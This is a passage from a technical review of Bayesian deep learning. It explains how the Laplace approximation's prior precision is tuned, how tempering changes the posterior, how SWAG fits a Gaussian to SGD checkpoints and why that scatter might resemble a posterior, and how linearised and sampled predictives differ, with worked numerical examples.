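The alternative uses the constant $Z$ from Bayes' rule, known as the marginal likelihood or evidence. It is the probability that the model gives to the training labels, averaged over the prior, and a good $\tau$ should make it high. For a network with $P$ weights, the Laplace approximation gives

$$\log Z(\tau) \approx \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \hat\theta) \;-\; \frac{\tau}{2}\|\hat\theta\|^2 \;+\; \frac{P}{2}\log\tau \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\log\det(G + \tau I)$$

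The first term measures how well the trained weights fit the labels. The next two come from the prior density at those weights. A high precision makes large weights improbable, but it also raises the density near zero. The determinant measures the volume of the posterior, which is larger when the curvature is low. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) notes that the fit and the prior density take little computation, since together they correspond to the usual training loss. The determinant takes much more, and in practice it requires a compressed GGN.

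Combining the last two terms makes the trade-off clearer. If $g_1, \dots, g_P$ are the eigenvalues of $G$, they add up to $-\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \log(1 + g_j/\tau)$. Each direction incurs a penalty that grows with the ratio of its prior variance to its posterior variance, and free directions incur none. A low precision is penalised because the prior spreads its probability over many weight settings that the data then rule out. A high precision is penalised through the norm of the weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the balance between them:

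$$\tau\,\|\hat\theta\|^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{P} \frac{g_j}{g_j + \tau}$$

Each term on the right is close to 1 for a direction the data determine well and zero for a free direction. The selected precision is therefore roughly the number of well-determined directions divided by the squared norm of the weights. In the one-weight example, with $\hat{w} = 0.897$ and $g = 2.06$, the selected precision is about 0.87, a little below the 1 used in training.

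Once the weights are fixed, the fit to the labels is a constant, so this condition depends only on the norm of the weights and the curvature, not on any prediction. The method therefore needs no validation data, but it also never checks whether the resulting probabilities are any good.

Daxberger and colleagues consider the marginal likelihood the more principled choice and made it the default in their library. It can also be used to update $\tau$ regularly during training, but in their experiments this worked reliably only when the Gaussian covered all the weights. When a good trained network was available, they recommended tuning $\tau$ afterwards and fitting the Gaussian over only the last layer's weights.

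Most of the evidence that the estimate is informative comes from comparing different models. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021) found that models with higher estimates tended to have higher test accuracy. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports that Lotfi and colleagues found the estimate performed poorly for model selection and objected that it covers only one of the posterior's many peaks. The *Primer* still considers it a reasonable approach.

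Setting $\tau$ for one fixed network can also go wrong. Edeling and Coveney found that maximising the marginal likelihood over all the weights made the prior variance excessively high, which they attributed to the many free directions. This may happen because the norm in the balance condition includes every weight, while the sum on the right counts only the directions that the data determine. They avoided the problem by computing both sides of the condition within their small set of high-curvature directions.

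### One function, two precisions

The selected precision depends on the norm of the weights, so it can change even when the network's function doesn't. A ReLU unit satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $\alpha$. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 therefore leaves every output of the network unchanged.

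The fit to the labels also stays the same, but the squared norm of the weights generally changes. The curvature changes too, since tripling a weight divides the gradient with respect to it by three. These effects would cancel if the prior precision changed in the same way as the curvature, but it can't, because a single number $\tau$ applies to every weight whatever its scale.

Pal and Rai prove that the answer changes with a model small enough to solve by hand. It is a regression with two positive weights, $f(x) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ax)$, and positive inputs, so that $f(x) = acx$. Let $\kappa$ be the sum of the squared training inputs divided by the noise variance, which measures how much the data say, and let $q = a^2 + c^2$ be the squared norm. The GGN has one non-zero eigenvalue, $\kappa q$, and the balance condition becomes

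$$\tau(\kappa q + \tau) = \kappa, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tau = \frac{-\kappa q + \sqrt{\kappa^2 q^2 + 4\kappa}}{2}$$

The gradient of $f$ with respect to the two weights is $(cx, ax)$, which lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue $\kappa q$. The linearised predictive variance is therefore $q x^2 / (\kappa q + \tau)$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, rescaling by 3 has the following effect:

| | $a = 1$, $c = 1$ | $a = 3$, $c = 1/3$ |
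|---|---|---|
| Function for positive $x$ | $x$ | $x$ |
| Squared norm $q$ | 2 | 9.11 |
| Selected precision | 0.232 | 0.099 |
| Predictive variance | $4.63\,x^2$ | $9.02\,x^2$ |
| Variance if the precision stays at 0.232 | $4.63\,x^2$ | $7.97\,x^2$ |

Most of the increase in variance happens even at a fixed precision, because the same spread in the weights now produces a larger spread in the output. Retuning the precision by maximising the marginal likelihood increases the variance further, because it lowers the precision to 0.099, while keeping the variance at $4.63\,x^2$ would require raising it to about 1.06. Validation tuning could find the higher value in this model. In a network with many units, each rescaled by a different factor, no single precision could undo all the changes.

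The effect on predictions is strongest when the data are weak. With $\kappa = 10$, the selected precision still falls from 0.488 to 0.110, but the variance multiplier rises only from 0.098 to 0.100.

The second version, with weights 3 and 1/3, is arguably not a legitimate starting point, because it isn't an exact MAP estimate. Among all rescalings of a network, the weight-decay penalty is smallest when each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms, so an exact MAP estimate would already be balanced. How much the problem matters in practice depends on how close ordinary training comes to that balance.

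### Rescaling to a standard form

To fix this, Pal and Rai rescale the network to a standard form before fitting the Gaussian. For each hidden unit, let $s$ be the norm of its incoming weights and bias, and $t$ the norm of its outgoing weights. The algorithm rescales each unit in turn so that $s^{1-\beta} = t^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ is a number from 0 to 1 (they call it $\gamma$). At $\beta = 0$ all incoming norms are 1, at $\beta = 1$ all outgoing norms are 1, and at $\beta = 0.5$ the two norms are equal. Rescaling one unit changes the norms of units in adjacent layers, so values of $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1 need repeated sweeps. The sweeps converged in every experiment, but for most values of $\beta$ there is no proof that they always do.

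In the two-weight model with $\beta = 0.5$, the algorithm turns the weights 3 and 1/3 back into 1 and 1. All rescaled copies of a network end up with the same weights, so they get the same precision and the same predictions. This is equivalent to leaving the weights unchanged and giving each one its own prior precision, adjusted to its scale.

To test this, Pal and Rai made 20 copies of their Fashion-MNIST network with random rescalings that left its outputs unchanged. With the standard method, the largest selected precision was 4.14 times the smallest. For some test image, two copies differed by 0.26 in the probability they gave to the same class. Copies with larger norms got lower precisions, with a correlation of $-0.97$ between the squared norm and the logarithm of the precision. Standardising the copies first removed the variation. They ran similar tests on larger networks:

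| Network and Gaussian | Test NLL, standard method | Test NLL, standard form first |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, diagonal, 20 rescaled copies | 0.391 | 0.364 |
| CIFAR-10 convolutional network, KFAC, as trained | 0.877 | 0.734 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet-101, last layer, as trained | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet-101, last layer, 10 rescaled copies | 1.073 | 0.707 |

The rows for networks "as trained" matter most to someone who wants to use the method, because users don't randomly rescale a network before deploying it. In a separate check, 20 independently trained Fashion-MNIST networks had nearly identical selected prior precisions, with a standard deviation of 0.016 in the logarithm, compared with 0.356 across random rescalings.

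But training can consistently produce weights at a bad scale. The CIFAR-10 network had no normalisation layers and very little weight decay, and the standard method made it badly underconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.526 at an accuracy of 0.774. Standardising the network first raised the mean confidence to 0.643 and roughly halved the ECE, from 0.248 to 0.130.

The scale can also affect comparisons between models. On CIFAR-10, after standardisation, the marginal likelihood was higher for a network with hidden layers of 64 units than for one with 128. When Pal and Rai rescaled the smaller network strongly and the larger one only mildly, the standard method selected the larger one in all 400 comparisons.

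The repair still leaves the answer dependent on a new setting, $\beta$. On Fashion-MNIST, the ECE ranged from 0.039 to 0.056 depending on its value. Pal and Rai choose $\beta$ by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is at least consistent once the scale is fixed. The repair doesn't apply across normalisation layers, which break this symmetry and are present in most large networks. For the ResNets, Pal and Rai could use it only with last-layer Laplace.

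### The same precision in a wider network

A prior precision tuned on a small network can also be wrong for a wider one with the same design. Suppose an output is the sum of $n$ weights, each multiplied by an input of 1. Under a prior with precision $\tau$, the output's variance is $n/\tau$, so doubling the width doubles the variance.

Bergna and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the prior precision of each weight matrix by a factor that depends on the width. The method relies on the Maximal Update Parametrization, which adjusts initialisation and learning rates so that training behaves similarly at every width. They prove that under certain conditions the best precision then converges to a fixed value as the width grows. On MNIST, tuning at a width of 128 and reusing the result at 4,096 made the search about 5,000 times faster and raised the NLL by 0.002. The speedup was usually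 much smaller for language models, with a median of 2.3 times over ten tasks when going from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters.

### Tempering the likelihood

The prior precision has almost no effect in directions that the data determine well. To change the width there, one can raise the likelihood to a power $T$ before multiplying it by the prior. The result is called a tempered or generalised posterior, and its Laplace covariance is

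$$\Sigma_T = (T\,G + \tau I)^{-1}$$

With a curvature of 1,000 and a prior precision of 1, lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.1 makes the variance about ten times larger. In a direction with zero curvature, the variance stays at 1.

*Addressing the Inconsistency in Bayesian Deep Learning via Generalized Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems that tempering is meant to fix, which require opposite changes to $T$. Statisticians usually take $T$ below 1 because their models are wrong in some respect. For example, if a model assumes constant noise but the real noise varies, the standard posterior can grow more confident in a bad answer as data accumulate. In deep learning, $T$ is usually above 1. Wenzel and colleagues found in 2020 that averaging over the standard posterior of a deep network predicted worse than ordinary training, and that a sharper posterior did better.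 One explanation is that benchmark datasets are curated and so have less label noise than the model assumes.

Chen and colleagues tested a range of powers $T$ on an MNIST network and a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, averaging over 50 sampled networks. Accuracy rose with $T$ and then levelled off. It levelled off above $T = 1$ with diagonal curvature, but below 1 with KFAC on MNIST, apparently because KFAC produced extremely large curvature values there. So the best $T$ depends partly on errors in the approximation, as well as on the model and the data.

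These results are weak evidence that tempering improves uncertainty estimates. As $T$ grows, the Gaussian shrinks towards the trained weights, so one would expect accuracy to plateau simply because the sampled networks get closer to the original one. The other measure was entropy. Lower entropy was counted as better on familiar images, which rewards confidence whether or not it is justified. Smaller values of $T$ did better on unfamiliar images, where higher entropy is desirable.

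Edeling and Coveney's average-loss posterior is an extreme case, with $T = 1/N$. It was well calibrated in regression but did badly on a network that generates molecules as strings of characters. The original network produced 8,692 chemically valid strings out of 10,000. Varying the weights along three directions gave 8,732 valid strings with the standard posterior but only 4,435 with the average-loss posterior.

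The main objection to tempering is that the result is tuned rather than inferred. Bayes' rule sets $T$ to 1. With any other value, the Gaussian's width depends on someone's choice about which predictions look right, as well as on the prior and the data. Chen and colleagues answer that, for small enough $T$, a tempered posterior is formally the same as an ordinary posterior for a modified model that is correctly specified. But the modified model involves the true distribution of the data, which nobody knows, and the argument gives little reason to use the values above 1 that are common in deep learning.

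A milder version of the same objection applies to choosing the prior precision after training. In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026) argue that a prior should describe which weights are plausible before fitting, whereas validation tuning and the marginal likelihood both set it from the results of fitting. They work with LoRA, which fine-tunes a large pretrained model by adding a product of two small matrices to some of its weight matrices.

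One method sets the prior before fine-tuning starts. A random change to the weights would shift the model's predictions on many examples, so the pretrained model's errors on different examples should be correlated, and more strongly if the prior is wide. The method measures this correlation on the fine-tuning data and solves for the prior's width. On the language model RoBERTa-large, this gave better NLL and calibration than choosing the width by marginal likelihood. The estimate uses the training labels, so it isn't a prior in the strictest sense, but it doesn't depend on the final weights.

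## SWAG, a Gaussian fitted to training checkpoints

SWAG starts from a trained network, runs more SGD at a constant learning rate, and fits a Gaussian to the weights that SGD passes through, without using the Hessian. The prior enters only through the weight decay in these extra steps, so trying a different prior means running them again. Like the prior precision in the Laplace approximation, the learning rate strongly affects the width of the Gaussian, and in practice people tune it on validation data.

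### The algorithm

SWAG builds on stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which Izmailov and colleagues introduced in 2018. Ordinary training lowers the learning rate towards the end so that the weights settle. SWA keeps the learning rate constant and fairly high so that the weights keep moving between good solutions, then averages those solutions. They argued that ordinary SGD stops near the edge of a region of good solutions, while the average lies closer to the middle.

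Maddox and colleagues kept this average as the mean of their Gaussian and added a covariance. Suppose the run saves $M$ checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$, usually one per epoch (a pass through the training set). The algorithm doesn't need to store them all. It keeps:

- a running mean of the weights, which ends up as the SWA solution $\theta_{\text{SWA}}$
- a running mean of the squared weights, $\overline{\theta^2}$
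- the last $K$ deviations $\theta_i - \bar\theta_i$, where $\bar\theta_i$ is the running mean at the time of checkpoint $i$

The deviations form the columns of a matrix $D$. At the end of the run, these quantities give two estimates of the covariance, which SWAG averages:

$$\Sigma_{\text{diag}} = \mathrm{diag}\!\left(\overline{\theta^2} - \theta_{\text{SWA}}^2\right), \qquad \Sigma_{\text{low}} = \frac{1}{K-1} D D^\top, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{2}\left(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \Sigma_{\text{low}}\right)$$

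The diagonal part records how much each weight varied, and the low-rank part records which weights varied together. On its own, the low-rank part would let the weights vary in at most $K$ directions.

To draw a network from the Gaussian, one generates a vector $z_1$ with one standard normal number per weight and a vector $z_2$ with $K$ of them, and computes

$$\tilde\theta = \theta_{\text{SWA}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\, \Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}\, z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\, D\, z_2$$

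The two random terms are independent, so their covariances add up to $\Sigma$. The computer never has to build the full covariance matrix.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Maddox and colleagues trained for 300 epochs and saved a checkpoint after each of the last 140 or so. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, they started from downloaded networks and ran only 10 more epochs, with four checkpoints per epoch. For all three datasets, they averaged the predictions of 30 sampled networks.

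### Two weights and three checkpoints

Suppose a network has two weights and the training run saves the checkpoints $(1, 3)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(3, 1)$. Their mean is $(2, 2)$. The two weights add up to 4 in each checkpoint, perhaps because the loss depends heavily on their sum.

The diagonal part can't represent this. For each weight, the mean of the squares is $14/3$ and the square of the mean is 4, so the variance is 0.667. Treating the weights as independent gives their sum a variance of 1.33, although the sum was the same at every checkpoint.

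For the low-rank part, the running means after each checkpoint are $(1, 3)$, $(1.5, 2.5)$ and $(2, 2)$, so the deviations are $(0, 0)$, $(0.5, -0.5)$ and $(1, -1)$. (The published algorithm also counts the starting weights in the running mean, which this example leaves out.) With $K = 3$, these give

$$\Sigma_{\text{low}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.625 & -0.625 \\ -0.625 & 0.625 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.646 & -0.313 \\ -0.313 & 0.646 \end{pmatrix}$$

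| Covariance | Variance of $w_1 + w_2$ | Variance of $w_1 - w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sample covariance of the checkpoints | 0 | 4 |
| Diagonal part | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Low-rank part | 0 | 2.5 |
| SWAG | 0.67 | 1.92 |

The low-rank variance of the difference is 2.5 instead of 4 because the early running means are close to the early checkpoints. This matters less in a long training run. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by measuring deviations from the mean of the retained checkpoints.

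The factor of one half keeps SWAG from counting each weight's variance twice. In the example, the diagonal part gives a variance of 0.667 and the low-rank part gives 0.625, and halving their sum gives 0.646, which is about right. But covariances between weights appear only in the low-rank part, so the same factor cuts them in half. The weights have a correlation of $-1$ across the checkpoints but $-0.48$ under the SWAG Gaussian, so their sum varies between SWAG samples even though it was the same at every checkpoint.

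Maddox and colleagues also tested other factors with a wide residual network on CIFAR-100. Factors below 1 gave a lower NLL, and 0.5 worked best over several runs, as the double counting would suggest.

In a large network, the diagonal part can be wrong by a much larger factor. If a million weights are perfectly correlated, each with variance $v$, the variance along the direction they share is a million times $v$. The diagonal part gives only $v$, because it spreads the same total variance evenly over a million directions. This would explain why Maddox and colleagues found that a diagonal-only SWAG had almost no variance along the main directions in which the checkpoints differed.

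### Recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics

Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. During training, each layer computes these statistics from the current batch. At test time it uses stored averages from training, which are correct only for weights close to the ones that produced them.

Suppose a feature is $wx$, where the input $x$ has mean 5 and standard deviation 1. With $w = 2$, the feature has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and the normalisation layer stores those values. If a draw from the Gaussian changes $w$ to 2.2, the feature's mean becomes 11 and its standard deviation 2.2. Normalising with the old values then gives an output with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.1, instead of the 0 and 1 that the next layer was trained on. In a deep network, errors like this can build up from layer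 to layer.

The remedy is to pass training images through each sampled network and recompute its batch normalization statistics, without gradients or weight updates. The SWA solution needs this too, since no training step used those exact weights. On CIFAR-100, Maddox and colleagues found that recomputing the statistics significantly improved the NLL of both independently trained networks they tested. A sample of the training data seems to be enough. Maddox and colleagues used 10% of it on ImageNet, and Sørensen and colleagues used the same share for recordings of sleeping rodents. Recomputing the statistics adds computation to each draw.

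### Why the scatter of SGD might resemble a posterior

Nothing in the algorithm refers to Bayes' rule, so it needs a separate argument for why its Gaussian should approximate the weight posterior.

At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient averaged over all examples is zero, but SGD estimates it from a small random batch, and the estimate usually isn't zero. With a constant learning rate, the weights therefore keep moving around the minimum. The loss pulls them back strongly in steep directions and weakly in flat ones, so one might expect them to spread further in flat directions, as the posterior does. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) worked out when this is true in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*.

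The case of a single weight is simple enough to solve exactly, as Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) do in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*. Let the loss be $\frac{1}{2}hx^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the minimum and $h$ is the curvature. SGD sees the gradient $hx$ plus random noise $\xi$ with mean zero and variance $s^2$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta(h x_t + \xi_t) = (1 - \eta h)\,x_t - \eta\,\xi_t$$

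Each step shrinks the old distance and adds new noise. The noise is independent of $x_t$, so the variances add:

$$v_{t+1} = (1 - \eta h)^2\, v_t + \eta^2 s^2$$

If $\eta h$ is between 0 and 2, the variance converges to a fixed value. Setting $v_{t+1} = v_t = v$ gives

$$v = \frac{\eta^2 s^2}{1 - (1 - \eta h)^2} = \frac{\eta s^2}{h(2 - \eta h)}$$

For small learning rates, the variance is roughly $\eta s^2 / 2h$. So it is inversely proportional to the curvature, as it is for a posterior, but it is also proportional to the learning rate.

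### How the learning rate sets the width

For $h = 2$ and $s^2 = 0.5$, the variance is 0.00126 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 0.0139, eleven times as large, at 0.1. It grows even faster near the limit of stability, reaching 1.125 at a learning rate of 0.9.

The posterior is the same in all three cases. If the training set has 1,000 examples and $h$ is the curvature of the average loss, including weight decay, the summed loss has a curvature of $1000h = 2000$ and the posterior variance is 0.0005. The SGD iterates have that variance only at a learning rate of about 0.004. Their variance is 2.5 times too large at 0.01 and 28 times too large at 0.1.

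Langevin methods avoid most of this dependence by adding artificial noise to each step, with variance proportional to $\eta$ instead of $\eta^2$. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) shows that with such noise, the limit for small steps depends on a temperature setting and not on the step size. In the example, if Langevin noise were the only noise, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 would increase the variance by only 10%. In practice, minibatch noise is also present and becomes negligible only with small steps, which explore the posterior slowly. SWAG relies entirely on minibatch noise.

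Mandt and colleagues found that momentum also changes the width, multiplying the covariance by a constant without changing its shape. The constant is 10 at the common momentum setting of 0.9.

The learning rate can also move the centre of the Gaussian. If the loss rises more slowly on one side of the minimum, the weights spend more time on that side, and their average shifts towards it. Hu and colleagues prove for one such loss that averaging reduces the scatter of the weights but doesn't remove the shift. The posterior mean also shifts towards the flatter side, but the size of its shift doesn't depend on the learning rate.

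### The noise also determines the shape

With many weights, the scatter has a shape as well as a width. Let $\bar H$ be the Hessian of the average loss, $V$ the covariance of the gradient from a single random example, and $b$ the batch size. For small learning rates, Mandt and colleagues derived the condition

$$\Sigma \bar H + \bar H \Sigma = \frac{\eta}{b} V$$

Their derivation assumes that:

- the gradient noise is Gaussian
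- its covariance is the same everywhere near the minimum
- the steps are small enough to treat SGD as a continuous process
- the loss is quadratic, with positive curvature in every direction

Some of these assumptions are stronger than necessary. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) gives an exact condition for larger steps, which adds the term $-\eta \bar H \Sigma \bar H$ to the left side. The noise must have a finite covariance but need not be Gaussian. Both this paper and *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) show that the scatter settles only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest curvature.

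The posterior covariance is $\bar H^{-1}/N$. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, so that $V$ is a multiple of the identity, then $\Sigma$ is a multiple of $\bar H^{-1}$. The scatter then has the same shape as the posterior, and the right learning rate would also give it the same width. Maddox and colleagues illustrate this case with a two-weight loss, $(x+y)^2 + 0.05(x-y)^2$, which is 20 times as curved along one diagonal as along the other. With equal noise in both directions, SGD reproduces the correct long, thin Gaussian.

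But gradient noise in real models isn't equally strong in every direction. If the model is correctly specified and there is plenty of data, $V$ is approximately equal to $\bar H$, for the same reason that the Fisher matrix equals the GGN. The solution is then $\Sigma = \frac{\eta}{2b} I$, so the scatter is the same in every direction and contains no information about the shape of the posterior. In the two-weight loss, the SGD variances along the two diagonals would be equal, even though the posterior variances would differ by a factor of 20.

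In neural networks, the noise does seem to increase with the curvature. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya et al., 2026) treats this as an empirical regularity and derives its consequences for larger steps. In the one-weight formula, setting $s^2 = \gamma h$, with $\gamma$ constant, gives a variance of $\eta\gamma / (2 - \eta h)$, which increases with the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1, a direction with a curvature of 10 has twice the variance of a nearly flat one, whereas a posterior would have much less variance in the steep direction.

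Mandt and colleagues measured how much the shape matters in small models, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For a linear regression on wine quality with 11 features, the divergence between the SGD scatter and the posterior was 18.7 at the theoretically best learning rate. It fell to 0.7 when they replaced the learning rate with a matrix that corrects for the noise covariance. On a protein dataset, the same change reduced it from 1,000.9 to 1.8. That matrix is as large as a full covariance matrix, so the correction isn't practical for a large network.

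### The sandwich covariance

Averaging the weights over many consecutive steps removes most of the dependence on the learning rate. If each average covers $T$ steps, the averages scatter around the minimum with a covariance of approximately

$$\frac{1}{bT}\,\bar H^{-1} V \bar H^{-1}$$

Statisticians call this a sandwich covariance because $V$ sits between two copies of $\bar H^{-1}$. When $V = \bar H$, the covariance reduces to $\bar H^{-1}/(bT)$. If each average covers one pass through the data (one epoch), then $bT = N$ and the result is the posterior covariance. Mandt and colleagues therefore proposed using averages over one epoch as approximate posterior samples.

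The one-weight example meets these conditions if the gradient variance of a single training example is 2, equal to the curvature, and each batch contains four training examples. One pass through the 1,000 training examples then takes 250 steps.

| | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the weight after a single step | 0.00126 | 0.0139 |
| Variance of averages over 250 steps | 0.00040 | 0.00049 |
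| Posterior variance | 0.00050 | 0.00050 |

The average at the lower learning rate is less accurate because the weight moves too slowly to explore the whole region in one epoch. In a model with many weights, the same problem affects the flattest directions. Mandt and colleagues show that the method needs a dataset that is large relative to the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Deep networks have directions with almost no curvature, so they are unlikely to meet this condition.

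Maddox and colleagues cite the sandwich covariance as a theoretical justification for SWAG and call the method a "sample based Laplace approximation". This justification is incomplete because the sandwich formula describes averages over many steps, while SWAG fits its covariance to individual checkpoints, which follow the first row of the table. Maddox and colleagues also tried estimators based on averages over blocks of steps, which would match the theory better, but saw no improvement.

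### Testing the theory on deep networks

If all the assumptions hold, the learning rate that brings the scatter closest to the posterior is

$$\eta^* = \frac{2b}{N} \cdot \frac{P}{\mathrm{tr}(V)}$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $\mathrm{tr}(V)$ is the total variance of the gradient noise. In the one-weight example this gives 0.004, as it should.

Maddox and colleagues computed $\eta^*$ for two image classifiers, VGG-16 and PreResNet-164, and got values between about 1 and 4. A normal learning rate for these networks is 0.1 or less, so the values were at least ten times too high. Maddox and colleagues suspect that the gradient noise is confined to relatively few directions, while the formula counts every weight. If only a tenth of the directions had any noise, for example, replacing $P$ with the number of noisy directions would lower $\eta^*$ tenfold.

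Such a noise covariance also violates the theory's assumption that there is noise in every direction. The assumption of positive curvature fails too, because the Hessian of the PreResNet-164 has negative eigenvalues. More favourably for the theory, the total noise variance stayed almost constant while SWAG collected its checkpoints. But this test measured only the total, so the noise could still have shifted between directions.

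The best evidence for SWAG comes from plots comparing its Gaussian with the training loss. Maddox and colleagues plotted the training loss of the PreResNet-164, including weight decay, along the main directions of variation in its SWAG covariance. The loss rose more slowly in directions where SWAG had more variance. They also plotted the loss over two planes, one spanned by the top two directions and the other by the third and fourth. In both planes, the loss contours lined up well with the SWAG Gaussian. The plots for other networks were similar.

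These plots need not conflict with the theory in which steep directions vary most, because the two compare different directions. Ignashin and colleagues sort directions by curvature across the whole Hessian. The plots cover only directions in which SGD had moved a long way, and it couldn't have moved far along a very steep one without a large rise in the loss. So the plots are good evidence that SWAG captures the relative widths of the loss within the region SGD explored. They are much weaker evidence about the absolute width, which still depends on the learning rate, or about directions outside that region.

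### Directions that SGD hardly explores

The weights in a set of 140 checkpoints can vary in at most 139 independent directions, while a ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million weights. A random direction in weight space is almost perpendicular to all 139, with an average squared overlap of about 0.001% with the space they span. Maddox and colleagues therefore expect SWAG to underestimate the variance along random directions.

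The diagonal part stops that variance from being zero, but only raises it to about the variance of a typical single weight during the run. Under the Laplace approximation, at least 95% of the directions in the ResNet-18 keep the full prior variance. With the prior standard deviation of 0.2 from the earlier weight-decay example, every weight would have to vary by about 0.2 between checkpoints for SWAG to match this. Standard initialisation gives the weights in the network's widest layers a standard deviation of about 0.02, so SGD would have to move them by around ten times their initial size. A narrower prior would reduce the shortfall.

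In nearly flat directions, the scatter also depends on how long the run lasts. Ignashin and colleagues show that the variance there keeps growing during training, roughly in proportion to the number of steps. In their experiments on vision and language models, these drifting directions were clearly separated from steeper ones, where the variance levelled off.

Weight decay eventually stops the drift, but slowly. A weight decay of 0.0005 gives an otherwise flat direction a curvature of 0.0005. At a learning rate of 0.01 without momentum, the pull back towards the minimum takes about 200,000 steps to have much effect. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images, that is more than 500 epochs. Momentum of 0.9 would cut this to about 50 epochs. In a shorter run, the measured variance, unlike the posterior variance, depends partly on when training stopped.

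### Choosing the learning rate, the number of steps and the rank

Because the theoretical learning rate is unusable, Maddox and colleagues suggest choosing the one that gives the best likelihood on validation data. This is reasonable, but it means that SWAG's width is tuned rather than inferred, as with a tempered posterior. The width was also tuned in a toy experiment in *Fast Uncertainty Estimates and Bayesian Model Averaging of DNNs*, an earlier paper by Maddox, Garipov and colleagues. SWAG matched the overall shape of a one-dimensional density with two peaks, while the Laplace approximation covered only one. The experiment had no gradient noise, and they picked the learning rate by comparing the fitted Gaussian with the known density. This can't be done for a real network, because nobody knows its true posterior density.

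Sørensen and colleagues tuned SWAG for two networks that classify sleep stages from brain and muscle recordings. They tried five learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01, a range over which the simple theory predicts a roughly hundredfold change in variance. They chose the rate by macro F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy averaged over the classes. The best rate was 0.001 for one network and 0.0003 for the other on the same data. Macro F1 depends only on the predicted class, so it is an indirect way to choose how uncertain the predictions should be.

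Li, Ouermi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories*, varied several settings for a network that predicts the paths of particles in a fluid. Their standard run took 1,000 steps. When they made the run too short, the sampled networks predicted nearly the same paths and showed no uncertainty. A user who saw only those predictions could easily mistake the lack of exploration for confidence. The paper recommends lowering the learning rate if the uncertainty looks too high everywhere, but a user can judge that only if they already have some idea of how uncertain the network should be.

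They judged the uncertainty still reasonable at a learning rate of 0.00000001, and attribute this to the large number of steps. The result is hard to explain, because 1,000 steps at that rate should barely move the weights unless the gradients are enormous.

The rank $K$ seems to matter less for accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Maddox and colleagues found that a PreResNet-56 with a rank of 20 was as accurate as the SWA solution. This is a weak test of the covariance, because the SWA solution doesn't use one. Li and colleagues examined how ranks of 10, 50 and 1,000 affected the uncertainty, and described the effect as "not straightforward". They settled on 100 as large enough for their models. Sørensen and colleagues also used a rank of 100, out of 200 checkpoints, but did not tune it.

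## From weights to logits, by sampling or by linearising

The Laplace approximation and SWAG both produce a Gaussian over the weights, and a prediction needs the distribution over logits that this Gaussian implies. The two common ways to get it are sampling and linearising. Sampling draws sets of weights from the Gaussian and runs the full network with each one. Linearising replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the trained weights, which makes the logits Gaussian. The two methods can give very different predictions from the same Gaussian. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, described below, accuracy was 22% with sampling and 81% with linearising.

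### The two predictives

The sampled predictive averages the softmax outputs of the sampled networks. Their logits can have any distribution, including one that is skewed or has several peaks. Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, describe Monte Carlo sampling as the usual way to predict from a Laplace posterior, and object to how much computation it takes.

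The linearised predictive starts from

$$f^{\text{lin}}_\theta(x) = f_{\hat\theta}(x) + J(x)(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

where the Jacobian $J(x)$ has one row per class and one column per weight. The input still passes through every nonlinear layer, and only the dependence on the weights has become linear. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is also Gaussian, so

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(f_{\hat\theta}(x),\; J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top\right)$$

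Suppose a logit has derivatives of 3 and $-1$ with respect to two independent weights, whose posterior variances are 0.04 and 0.25. Linearising the network around its trained weights gives the logit a variance of $9 \times 0.04 + 1 \times 0.25 = 0.61$ and a mean equal to the trained network's output. Researchers also call this linearised predictive the GLM predictive, because a model that is linear in its weights, followed by a softmax, is a generalised linear model.

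In regression with Gaussian noise, the linearised predictive distribution has a closed form, so it needs no sampling. Classification still requires averaging the softmax over the Gaussian logits, but drawing ten logits takes much less computation than drawing millions of weights.

### Last-layer Laplace and SWAG

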